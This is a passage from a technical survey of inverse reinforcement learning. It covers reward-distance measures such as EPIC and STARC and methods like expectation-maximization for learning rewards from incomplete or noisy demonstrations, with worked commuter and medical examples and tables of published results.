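| (1.28, 2.66) | True weights, doubled | 4.05 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | Maximum Margin Planning | 2.03 | 0 or 0.59 (tie) | 0.15 |
| (0.89, 1) | Ng and Russell, penalty factor 2 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.32 |
| (0.14, 2.03) | Boltzmann fit to the nervous commuter | 1.88 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
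| (−0.43, 1) | Ng and Russell, penalty factor 1.5 | 3.67 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Direct distance ranks the doubled weights as the least accurate, although they would never lead to a wrong choice. EPIC ranks them as the most accurate, and ranks the only weights with the wrong sign for speed as the least accurate. But EPIC does not predict the result of every test. For example, it places the weights from Maximum Margin Planning closer to the true weights than (0.89, 1), but they leave the Highway and Back Street tied, so they don't determine which is better if Park Road closes.

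Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss from using the learned reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward and K measures how thinly the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the best policies use. The bound also applies in environments the learner has never encountered, as long as the coverage includes the transitions that matter there. However, it can be very loose. For a grid of 256 squares with five moves and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 256² × 5 = 327,680. The result is useful mainly as proof that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does.

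In the main experiment, an agent had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Reward functions were learned by several methods, and the distance of each from the true reward was measured. New policies were then trained on the learned rewards, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. A policy's return is better the closer it is to zero.

| Reward function | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
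|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons of trajectories | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. The learner had imitated the demonstrator successfully but produced a reward that was useless for training other agents, which a test of imitation alone would not have detected.

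Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat the measure. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one decoy state, which it rates above the real goal. An agent moving at random rarely reaches the decoy, so the distance measured over its transitions is small. Over an expert's path, the distance is practically zero. Only a mixture of random and expert movement reached the decoy often enough to reveal the problem, giving a distance of 0.397. Any test that treats the reward as a black box has this weakness, because it can only detect errors in the transitions it samples.

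### STARC and later measures

EPIC samples next states regardless of whether an action can lead to them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses the environment's transition probabilities to concentrate on more realistic transitions. Skalse and colleagues note that DARD does not provide a bound on the loss.

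The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family of measures also uses the transition probabilities, and ignores a further difference between rewards that has no effect on behaviour. The driver's shortcut across the railway was worth 3 with the crossing open and −5 with it closed, and each happened half the time. A reward of −1 in both cases has the same average and leads to the same choices, so STARC treats the two rewards as equivalent, while EPIC generally does not.

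One way to compute the STARC standard form is

c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where S′ now follows the real transition probabilities and V is the value of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The next steps are to divide each standard form by its size and measure the distance d between the results. This distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

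Now suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

V(π₁) − V(π₂) ≤ U × (max V − min V) × d

where every V is a value under the true reward and U is a constant. They also prove a matching lower bound: some such switch costs at least a fixed fraction of (max V − min V) × d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property when the loss is expressed as a share of the total range of values, which Skalse and colleagues argue is the relevant comparison.

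"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. The results were less accurate in a continuous robot-arm task, where STARC had to be estimated by sampling. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0, but the four rewards compared were still ranked correctly.

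STARC's guarantee applies to one set of transition probabilities. Suppose the railway crossing is now open 90% of the time. The shortcut is then worth 2.2 on average under the original reward but still −1 under the flattened one. The driver should now take the shortcut instead of the main road, which is worth 1, but a driver who follows the flattened reward won't. Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance with the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used. When those are unknown, EPIC has the advantage of not depending on them.

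Missing transitions can also distort reward comparisons. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) generated many shaped versions of one reward in an environment with eight states. EPIC's standard form should have given them all the same value, and did so when the sample included every transition. With about a third of the transitions missing, the values had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. Their measure, SRRD, averages over the transitions in the sample and adds terms to cancel any remaining shaping. They avoid STARC because computing V can take about as much work as the planning that these distances are meant to replace.

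A small distance also does not guarantee that training will succeed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between rewards written by language models and the benchmarks' own rewards. On a set of robot-arm tasks, most methods produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Yet distance was almost uncorrelated with benchmark score (−0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated movement tasks). EPIC's guarantee applies to the best policy for each reward, but these scores came from policies trained for a limited time, so they also depend on how easy each reward is to learn from. The paper also measured distance only on transitions that a competent policy visited, the kind of narrow sample that Mirage exploits.

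### Demonstrators who err and records with gaps

Agreement with the demonstrator is the wrong measure when the demonstrator makes mistakes. For example, a driver whose true weights are 2 for speed and 1 for quiet might be too nervous to merge and take Park Road every day, even though the Highway is worth 6 to the driver and Park Road only 4. A learner that copies this driver perfectly scores 100% on learned behaviour accuracy but loses 2 per trip, while one that recovers the true weights scores 0% but recommends the Highway and loses nothing.

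When the record is incomplete, a test set held back from it has the same gaps as the training set, so testing does not reveal the errors those gaps cause. In the medical example from Benac and colleagues, where the data omit blood pressure, a policy of always prescribing Treatment B matches 75% of cases in both the training and test sets, so the test does not show that the policy is harming the other patients. The test set has to be more complete than the training set. A hospital could record blood pressure for a few hundred new patients, and the navigation app could log the traffic reports for a month.

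Skalse and colleagues point out that even a complete test set can show only that the reward is accurate for situations like those in the set, and that a policy that optimises the reward will tend to reach different ones.

### Checks without a true reward

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance measures for data that include the true rewards, because these measures don't require training a policy. Records of human behaviour almost never include the true rewards. Benac and colleagues explain that analysts in healthcare often use IRL just to describe what clinicians are aiming for, so there may be no later policy performance to measure either.

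The best remaining check is to predict choices in new conditions, such as after the tunnel opens. The Boltzmann model fitted to the nervous commuter predicts that the commuter will take the tunnel on 12% of trips, compared with 26% for the original fit. If the tunnel involves no merging, the nervous commuter will probably take it on more than 12% of trips, and we will be able to tell from the trip counts that something is wrong with the weights.

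A less demanding check is whether the learned reward is higher for good behaviour than for bad. *PROF* (2025) scores a reward function by how often it rates expert trajectories above versions with added noise and above other trajectories of unknown quality. This can catch a badly wrong reward, but it assumes that the expert is better than the alternatives. It would also do little to distinguish the five sets of weights in the commuter table, because they all rate a Park Road trip above any substitute.

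Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards that different methods produce and trusting the largest group that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a behavioural model, because they may then all make the same error, such as inferring a dislike of speed from behaviour caused by nervousness. They also suggest collecting a large, reliable dataset once and fitting a proxy reward to it. If the proxy's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε, any other reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus ε, but ε is difficult to establish.

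People can also watch the resulting behaviour and judge it. In a small study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of robots. Their ratings of whether the robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for tabletop tasks, but only 0.26 for humanoid robots and 0.36 for care robots. Success in the humanoid and care tasks depended on things that are hard to judge from a video, such as speed and contact force.

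### Varying the record and the demonstrator separately

A simulation can show how much each fault contributes to the error if the experimenter varies the faults one at a time. Suppose the app loses half of the Highway trips, leaving 9 Highway, 72 Park Road and 10 Back Street. The Boltzmann fit is (0.47, 1.51). Now suppose the record is complete, but half of the Highway trips are made on Park Road instead because of nerves, so the log contains 9, 81 and 10. The fit is (0.50, 1.60), which has almost the same ratio. An experimenter who introduced both faults together could not tell from the fit which one had caused the error.

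A sound test would therefore run as follows:

1. Choose a true reward and compute the best policy for it.
2. Simulate demonstrators with random slips at several values of β, and others with a systematic error, such as avoiding one action. Record each one's suboptimality gap.
3. Hide different shares of each demonstrator's steps, from none to most. Do this once at random and once in a way that depends on the state or action.
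4. Run every method on every combination, including an optimal demonstrator with a complete record, and repeat with new random data.
5. Measure inverse learning error against the best policy, in the original environment and in several altered ones. Add EPIC or STARC with broad coverage.

Demonstrators who make systematic errors need to be tested separately, because the size of the gap does not show how misleading their behaviour is. The nervous commuter with only two Highway trips has a gap of 0.23, half the original commuter's, but the Boltzmann model recovers the original commuter's weights exactly and gets the nervous commuter's wrong.

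Hiding steps also leaves less data, which by itself increases the error. To separate this effect from that of the gaps in the record, the experimenter can also test the learner on a complete record with the same number of visible steps. Scoring must use the full simulation, including everything hidden from the learner. Settings such as λ, β and the prior must be chosen without the true reward, since nobody applying the method to real people will have it.

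Shahryari plots inverse learning error against the amount of noise in the observations, assuming that the demonstrator follows the optimal policy. A method that performs well in this test may still fail when the demonstrator also makes mistakes. If a method returns the whole feasible reward set, a single error value is not enough, and the natural measure is the largest loss over the set.

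## Missing and noisy steps in a demonstration

Suppose a roadside camera, rather than the navigation app, records the commuter's route. We know that it detects half of the Park Road trips, five in six Highway trips and every Back Street trip. Over the same 100 days, it records 36 trips on Park Road, 15 on the Highway and 10 on Back Street. The car reached work every day, so the camera missed 39 trips.

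A learner can ignore the missing trips, assign each one to its most likely route, or average over all the routes the commuter might have taken. The table shows the Boltzmann model fitted to the trip counts from each method.

| Treatment | Highway | Park Road | Back Street | β·w (speed, quiet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trips only | 15 | 36 | 10 | (0.42, 0.86) |
| Most likely route for each gap | 15 | 75 | 10 | (0.61, 1.41) |
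| Average over possible routes | 18 | 72 | 10 | (0.64, 1.33) |

Ignoring the gaps makes the commuter look less decisive. The estimated weight on quiet is still about twice the weight on speed, but both weights fall by a third, and the model predicts Park Road on 59% of days instead of 72%. The error arises because the camera misses trips on some routes more often than on others. If it missed half the trips on every route, the visible proportions would be right and the learner would only have less data.

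Filling each gap with the most likely route has the opposite effect. Each missing trip has a 92% chance of having been on Park Road, so this method assigns all 39 to Park Road, including the three that were on the Highway. Only averaging over the possible routes recovers the original counts.

### Using only the visible steps

*Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (Bogert and Doshi, 2014) introduced the patrol task that Shahryari later adapted, in which a robot must reach a goal without being seen. In the 2014 version, the watcher sees only part of the route that two other robots patrol and does not use sound.

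Bogert and Doshi's learner compares observed and predicted features only in the places it can see. A feature that occurs only in hidden places, such as turning round beyond a corner, is then missing from the maximum-entropy gradient, so an ordinary gradient method cannot learn its weight. They used a gradient-free search method, which can still work because a hidden turn affects when the patroller comes back into view.

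In tests with physical robots, the learner could see about 10% of the area. Its success rate rose to about 60% as it watched for longer. It also needed a model of how the patrollers avoid each other in the narrow hallway. Without one, it learned their behaviour no more accurately with a full view than with a 10% view.

### Averaging over what might have happened

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, extended maximum-entropy learning to use the gaps as well. Let y be the visible part of a trajectory, h the hidden part and f(y, h) the feature totals of the two together. P̃(y) is the share of demonstrations whose visible part is y. The learner cannot compute the demonstrator's features directly, so it averages over the possible hidden parts:

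f̃ = Σ P̃(y) Σ P(h | y) f(y, h)

The outer sum runs over visible parts and the inner sum over ways to complete them. The difficulty is that P(h | y) depends on the weights, which the learner is still trying to find. As a result, the maximum-entropy problem is no longer convex and may have no closed-form solution. Bogert and colleagues adopt an approximation from earlier work on hidden variables, which ignores the way P(h | y) shifts as the model changes. The solution then has the usual exponential form:

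P(y, h) = exp(w·f(y, h)) / Z(w)

The learner now looks for the weights that make the visible parts most probable, by maximising

L(w) = Σ P̃(y) log P(y; w)

For any hidden part h, the definition of conditional probability gives

log P(y; w) = log P(y, h; w) − log P(h | y; w)

Averaging the right side over h, with probabilities computed from the current weights wₜ, splits L into two parts:

L(w) = Q(w) + C(w)

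Q(w) = Σ P̃(y) Σ P(h | y; wₜ) log P(y, h; w)

C(w) = −Σ P̃(y) Σ P(h | y; wₜ) log P(h | y; w)

C is at its smallest when w = wₜ, because the average of −log p is smallest when p is the distribution used for the averaging. Any new weights that raise Q therefore raise L by at least as much. Substituting the exponential form into Q gives

Q(w) = w·f̃ₜ − log Z(w)

where f̃ₜ is the average feature total computed with wₜ. This is the log-likelihood of a complete record whose features are f̃ₜ, so the learner can maximise it with the ordinary maximum-entropy method. The resulting algorithm is called expectation-maximization (EM):

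1. Choose starting weights.
2. Expectation step: use the current weights to compute the probability of each way to fill the gaps, and average the features over them.
3. Maximization step: fit new weights to those features as if the record were complete.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

For the commuter, the probability that a missing trip was on a given route is proportional to the route's share of trips times the chance that the camera misses a trip on that route. Starting from equal shares, the product is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for Park Road, 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 for the Highway and 0 for Back Street. Park Road is three times as likely as the Highway, so it receives 29.25 of the 39 missing trips. Adding its 36 visible trips gives Park Road a total of 65.25.

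| Round | Missing trips assigned to Park Road | Missing trips assigned to Highway | Park Road's share | Fitted β·w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 9.8 | 0.65 | (0.70, 1.18) |
| 2 | 34.6 | 4.4 | 0.71 | (0.65, 1.30) |
| 3 | 35.7 | 3.3 | 0.72 | (0.64, 1.33) |

Further rounds approach 36 and 3, the true numbers.

### Local optima and the cost of long gaps

Each round raises L or leaves it unchanged, but L can have several peaks or a flat top. Suppose the camera had seen all 72 Park Road trips and none of the other 28. Starting from equal shares, EM assigns 14 of the missing trips to the Highway and 14 to Back Street, then stops. If it starts with the Highway three times as likely as Back Street, it stops at 21 and 7, which fits the visible data equally well.

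Bogert and colleagues run EM from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest entropy. In this example, that rule would select 14 and 14, but it cannot recover the real split of 18 and 10.

The expectation step also takes much more computation as gaps get longer. If a robot could be in any of 10 hidden positions and take any of four actions at each step, a five-step gap can be filled in up to 40⁵ ways, or about 100 million. With two hidden robots, the figure is 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶.

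*Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* (Bogert and Doshi, 2017) considers two ways to avoid listing every possible completion. The forward-backward algorithm passes probabilities forward and backward between neighbouring steps. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the gap but exponentially with the number of robots. Gibbs sampling instead starts with a random completion and repeatedly redraws one part of it, given the neighbouring steps. Averaging the features over many draws approximates f̃.

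The patrol simulations used 230 runs at each level of visibility. The best version resampled one robot's state and action together, and it learned the patrollers' behaviour more accurately than the other methods when little of the hallway was visible. Resampling larger groups took so long that many runs reached the 25-minute limit. The method that ignored the gaps timed out least often, so averaging over the gaps helps only if the learner can finish in time.

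### Tracking a fugitive and sorting balls

Bogert and colleagues first tested EM on a simulated drone that tracks a fugitive across a grid of 12 squares, some hidden by forest. Each method received up to 50 trajectories of five steps. With a fixed set of hidden squares, ordinary maximum entropy ignored the gaps, and its inverse learning error stayed well above zero. The errors of EM and the 2014 visible-steps method eventually reached zero. When the hidden squares changed between trajectories, only EM could use the data, because the other two methods need the same squares to be hidden in every trajectory.

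In the second test, a person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour, handling the 12 soft clay balls gently and the 12 hard ones normally. Cameras recorded the movements but not the force of the grip, so part of each action was hidden. A robot arm then learned from a single demonstration and sorted the balls itself.

| Method | Balls sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, gaps ignored | 23 | 1 | 11 |
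| Visible-steps method from 2014 | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Expectation-maximization | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy, grip type supplied | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM could infer the grip because gentle movements usually take longer. The state included the duration of the previous action, and the learner already knew how each grip affected that duration. Bogert and colleagues point out that filling in the most likely action would be unreliable because both grips usually change the ball's position in the same way.

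EM matched the behaviour of the learner that was given the grip, but it learned different reward weights. The other learner gave gentle handling a weight of about 0.50 for each kind of clay ball, whereas EM gave it 0.37 for one kind and only 0.01 for the other. The 0.01 weight was enough for the robot to handle those balls gently in this task, but it might not be if gentle handling had greater drawbacks.

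### Noisy sensors

In an early treatment that Osa and colleagues describe, Kitani and colleagues (2012) extended maximum-entropy learning to forecast people's activities from noisy images. Shahryari and Doshi (2017) let the observation depend on the demonstrator's action as well as the state. If o is the sequence of observations and τ the true trajectory, Bayes' theorem gives

P(τ | o) ∝ P(τ) × Π P(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

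The last factor is the observation model, the probability of each sensor reading given what the demonstrator was doing. The expectation step averages features over P(τ | o), and the maximization step is the same as before. A missing trip fits the same formula if we treat "nothing seen" as an observation.

Suppose the original app logs 10% of Highway trips as Park Road and 10% of Park Road trips as Highway. On average, the log will contain 23.4 Highway trips, 66.6 Park Road trips and 10 Back Street trips. Fitting the weights directly to this log gives (0.69, 1.21). A trip logged as Highway has a 31% chance of having been on Park Road, but the Highway is still the more likely route, so replacing each entry with its most likely route changes nothing. EM recovers the correct counts because it weights each possible route by its probability.

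In Shahryari and Doshi's version of the patrol, the hidden robot listens to a patroller's movements. Loudness falls with the square of distance, so a single reading suggests where the patroller is, but the robot needs two successive readings to tell whether it is approaching. The observation model therefore fits a curve to the loudness over each time step. When the patroller is in view, the learner uses the robot's range sensor instead.

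They compared this averaging method with one that builds a most likely trajectory by picking the most likely state and action separately at each step, and with attacking at a random time. In ten runs each with physical robots, averaging succeeded seven times, the most likely trajectory four times and random attacks once. The difference between seven and four could easily be due to chance, but averaging also had the lower inverse learning error of the two in simulations as the noise increased.

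Even when we know exactly how a sensor behaves, its readings may not determine the probability of each state. *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert and Kothe, 2023) gives an example with three states and two signals. The second signal appears 5% of the time in states 1 and 3, and 45% of the time in state 2. If it appears in 10% of all readings, state 2 must have a probability of 12.5%, but any split of the remaining 87.5% between states 1 and 3 fits the readings.

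The features sometimes determine a single distribution. In Bogert and Kothe's example, the only feature distinguishes state 1 from the other two. A maximum-entropy model must therefore give states 2 and 3 equal probability, so the three states have probabilities of 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. If several distributions still satisfy both conditions, Bogert and Kothe choose the one with the highest entropy. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) applies this principle to the causal-entropy method, using EM to find the weights.

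### Computing the likelihood of a gap directly

Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, avoid both listing and sampling the paths through a gap. Suppose a taxi's GPS signal disappears at junction A and returns at D. The taxi goes from A to B with probability 0.6 or to C with probability 0.4. It then continues to D with probability 0.5 from B or 0.25 from C. The probability of reaching D is

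0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4

On a larger map, let ρ(s) be the probability of reaching s after the signal disappears at A. Then ρ(A) = 1, and for every other state

ρ(s) = Σ P(s | s′) ρ(s′)

where the sum runs over the states s′ that lead to s, and P(s | s′) combines the driver's policy with the transition probabilities. This is a system of linear equations, one per state. Multiplying ρ(D) into the likelihood accounts for every path through the gap, whatever its length. The learner can then improve the weights by following the gradient of the likelihood, without a separate expectation step.

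Gaps in trips to the same destination can share one matrix, so the number of systems to solve depends on the number of destinations and features, not the number of gaps. However, if a driver can circle back, ρ(s) is the expected number of visits to s rather than the probability of reaching it. Sengadu Suresh and Doshi (2022), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, object that the method requires a system without cycles, which is rare in practice. Mai and colleagues prove that their equations can have unique solutions even with cycles, but ρ(s) is still an expected count in that case.

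They tested the method on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links. They removed one continuous stretch from each trip, always leaving the first and last links visible. They varied the probability of removing each link up to 0.9, with ten random versions of the data. They scored the learned rewards by the log-likelihood of the complete trips.

Below a probability of 0.4, the methods differed little. At 0.9, direct computation did clearly better than the others, and EM did worse than using only the visible segments. This version of EM searched only for paths of up to five or eight links, and discarded a gap if it found none. The result therefore shows that cutting the search short can harm EM, and would not necessarily apply to the forward-backward algorithm or Gibbs sampling.

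Linear equations also helped on trips without gaps, where computing the likelihood and its gradient took 1.5 seconds, compared with 96.1 seconds for the usual iterative method. The two methods led to nearly identical weights.

### Combining gaps, noise and a prior

Sengadu Suresh and Doshi use a Bayesian version of the same idea. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable set of weights given the data and a prior. Their method, marginal MAP, sums over everything the learner did not see before looking for that maximum. If o is now the visible observations in a demonstration, it maximises

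P(w) × Π [ Σ P(o | τ) P(τ | w) ]

The product runs over demonstrations and the sum over complete trajectories. P(o | τ) is the observation model, and P(τ | w) comes from the Boltzmann-rational model of the demonstrator. The learner maximizes this expression directly by gradient ascent. To reduce the number of terms in the sum, it searches forwards from the last observation before a gap and backwards from the first one after it, and keeps only the possibilities that appear in both searches.

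The first test of marginal MAP used a fugitive crossing a 4 × 4 grid. With 10–40% of steps hidden and 30% sensor noise, marginal MAP had a lower inverse learning error than a version of EM extended to handle noise, although EM ran slightly faster. In one example with four of 15 steps hidden, the true weights were −0.5 and −1 for two places to avoid and 0.1 for the goal. Marginal MAP estimated −0.72, −0.84 and 0.69. The signs and ranking are right, but the estimated weight on the goal is nearly seven times its true value.

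The second test used a robot that watched a person sort onions on a conveyor belt and put the blemished ones in a bin. The 12 demonstrations averaged 135 steps each, of which only about four were hidden when someone walked in front of the camera. The researchers removed more steps at random for some comparisons. They estimated that the vision system was wrong about 30% of the time.

| Method | Blemished onions in bin | Good onions in bin | Good onions left on belt | Blemished onions left on belt |
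|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal MAP | 23 | 2 | 18 | 7 |
| Expectation-maximization | 16 | 10 | 15 | 9 |

With marginal MAP, 92% of the onions the robot put in the bin were blemished, compared with 61.5% with EM. Marginal MAP also learned more than ten times faster on this larger task. The robot used the same kind of vision system when it sorted the onions itself, so some of the mistakes may come from misjudging an onion rather than from a wrong reward.

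### Learning while observations arrive

A robot waiting to slip past a patrol cannot spend all its time recalculating. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion*, update the features as each batch of trajectories arrives. If the learner has already processed n trajectories with average features f̃_old, and m new ones have average features f̃_new after filling their gaps, the update is

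f̃ = (n f̃_old + m f̃_new) / (n + m)

EM then starts from the previous weights. The learner needs to store only n, the average and the weights, but it never re-estimates the missing steps in earlier data. Poor early estimates therefore stay in the average, though they count for less as data accumulate.

Arora and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the learned weights approaches that of the true weights as data accumulate, but their bound on the gap is loose. With 239 trajectories in their patrol task, it guarantees with 80% confidence only that the two log-likelihoods differ by at most 180.

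In the experiments, online and batch EM eventually reached similar accuracy with 30% or 70% of the area visible, but the online version was up to four times faster. Batch EM ran out of time in more than half of the low-visibility runs and succeeded in at most 40% of runs at any visibility. The online version succeeded in about 65% of runs with a full view. Most of this improvement came from finishing on time, not from learning a better reward.

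### Unknown detection rates

All methods that average over gaps or noise require a model of how the record became incomplete. This is easy to specify when a wall hides certain places, because a missing robot must be behind the wall. It is harder when the sensor sometimes fails to detect things in plain view.

Suppose we know that 39 of the commuter's trips are missing but not how often the camera misses each route. The table shows three explanations that reproduce the camera's counts exactly.

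| Assumption about the missing trips | Highway | Park Road | Back Street | β·w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses every route equally often | 25 | 59 | 16 | (0.42, 0.86) |
| All were on the Highway | 54 | 36 | 10 | (0.74, 0.54) |
| All were on Back Street | 15 | 36 | 49 | (−0.37, 0.06) |

The commuter may like quiet more than speed, like speed more than quiet, or dislike speed. Running EM on the weights and detection rates together does not determine which. If it starts from equal shares and a 50% detection rate on every route, it assigns 13 missing trips to each, adjusts the rates to match and stops after one round. A different starting point gives a different answer, even with a longer log.

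The learner needs separate evidence about the sensor. Sengadu Suresh and Doshi measured their vision system's error rate. For the commuter, a second camera would be enough if it misses trips independently of the first. If the first camera caught half of the Park Road trips that the second one recorded, its detection rate there is about 50%.

### Recent work on incomplete demonstrations

The methods described so far date mainly from 2014 to 2022. Some recent work uses incomplete demonstrations for purposes other than inferring the demonstrator's reward. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) uses them to guide an agent's exploration as it learns a task. *Spacetime Splines for Adaptive Robot Motions* (2026) treats a partial demonstration as part of a longer movement. It jointly estimates which part the demonstration covers and the shape of the whole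 movement, so complete and partial examples can contribute to the same model.

Within IRL, Benac and colleagues study unrecorded variables instead of missing steps.

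## Variables the demonstrator saw and the data lack

In the medical example from Benac and colleagues, doctors use blood pressure to guide their choices, but the data omit it. Two patients can therefore have identical records and different treatments. A policy based on the recorded variables must handle both patients the same way, so it cannot match both decisions.

Without the missing variable, a policy matches the most decisions, 75%, by always choosing Treatment B. A policy that randomises can reproduce the proportions of the two treatments, but it has no information about which patients need which one. If it gives Treatment A to a random quarter of patients, it treats 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of all patients correctly, which is worse than always choosing B.

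### The smallest change that makes the actions look optimal

Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to have been right. They give each trajectory n its own set of numbers zₙ, which stands in for everything the record omits about that trajectory, and look for the smallest set that explains the actions:

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖, with the total mismatch between the recorded actions and the optimal policy at most ζ

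If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. At the other extreme, zₙ could list the trajectory's actions, which would explain all of them without helping us infer the reward.

The size of zₙ is meaningless if the learner can rescale it. If the reward contained a term c·zₙ with c free to vary, doubling c would let the learner halve zₙ without changing any behaviour. Benac and colleagues therefore fix how zₙ enters the reward:

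r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙₖₐ

Here x is the recorded part of the state, and r̄ is a reward function that all trajectories share. The sum runs over K centres μₖ placed among the recorded states. The kernel κ equals 1 at its centre and decreases with distance, so zₙₖₐ is a bonus or penalty for action a near centre k in trajectory n. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries zₙₖₐ. Each entry counts once per trajectory, however many decisions it affects.

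The learner fits the model in two phases:

1. Set every zₙ to zero and fit r̄ to all the trajectories. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the actions plus a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equations, which the learner can only check on recorded transitions.
2. Freeze r̄. Then fit the zₙ, the centres and the action values Q together.

The loss in the second phase is

−log-likelihood + λ × (Bellman error) + α × (size penalty) + β × (anchor)

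The size penalty adds up the absolute values in zₙ and the length of each centre's block of numbers, which pushes unneeded centres towards zero. The anchor measures how far the Q values at zₙ = 0 have moved from those of the first phase. Without it, the learner could improve the fit by adjusting Q and leave zₙ misleadingly small.

A simplified version of the medical example shows what the penalty does. It has one recorded state and one decision per patient, and the penalty is α times the sum of absolute values. The first phase sets B's reward log 3 ≈ 1.10 above A's, which gives the observed 75:25 split. The second phase raises the reward of the treatment each patient received until its probability reaches 1 − α, where a further increase would add more to the penalty than to the log-likelihood.

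With α = 0.1, each B patient needs a perturbation of 1.10 and each A patient needs 3.30, for an average of 1.65. With α = 0.3, the B patients need none and each A patient needs 1.95, for an average of 0.49. Because the same data can give very different perturbation sizes, only sizes computed with the same settings are comparable. Benac and colleagues keep the sharpness of the policy fixed for this reason.

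### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

The experiments cover three kinds of task. In the navigation tasks, an agent moves to the centre of a square and then turns left or right according to a hidden variable. Two of these tasks add a second turn, which depends on either the same hidden variable or an independent one. In a cancer simulator, the demonstrator decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. The third kind uses data from 1,684 real intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Clinicians could give these patients fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

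| Task | What the learner sees | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with perturbations | Average size of zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but dormant tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Dormant and damaged tissue, time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
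| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden variable matters; ordinary IRL was already almost perfect elsewhere. With one hidden variable, the perturbation was about the same size whether that variable controlled one turn or two, but it was more than twice as large with two hidden variables. In the other tasks, hiding useful variables increased the perturbation. Adding weak predictors to the intensive-care data barely changed it, so its size does not depend only on the number of missing variables.

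The perturbations also show where the record is missing information. When only time was visible in the cancer simulator, ordinary IRL made most of its errors around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest perturbations appeared near those months. An analyst with real data could use the perturbations to choose which decisions to ask the doctors about.

### What the perturbation size can establish

The size of the perturbation depends only on the data and the settings, so we cannot use it to tell a missing variable from a mistake. Suppose we apply the simplified version to the commuter's 100 trips, treating each trip as a separate trajectory. With α = 0.1, the average perturbation is 2.0, whether the trips away from Park Road were random mistakes or responses to an unrecorded traffic report.

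Benac and colleagues assume near-optimal experts, so their result is only the minimum information that must be missing if that assumption holds. The experiments do not test the assumption. None of the nine settings in the table is known to give the learner everything the demonstrator saw, and none uses a demonstrator known to make mistakes. Settings of both kinds would be useful controls, because a perturbation can also absorb errors from a poorly fitted shared reward. Each result also comes from a single set of demonstrations, without error bars.

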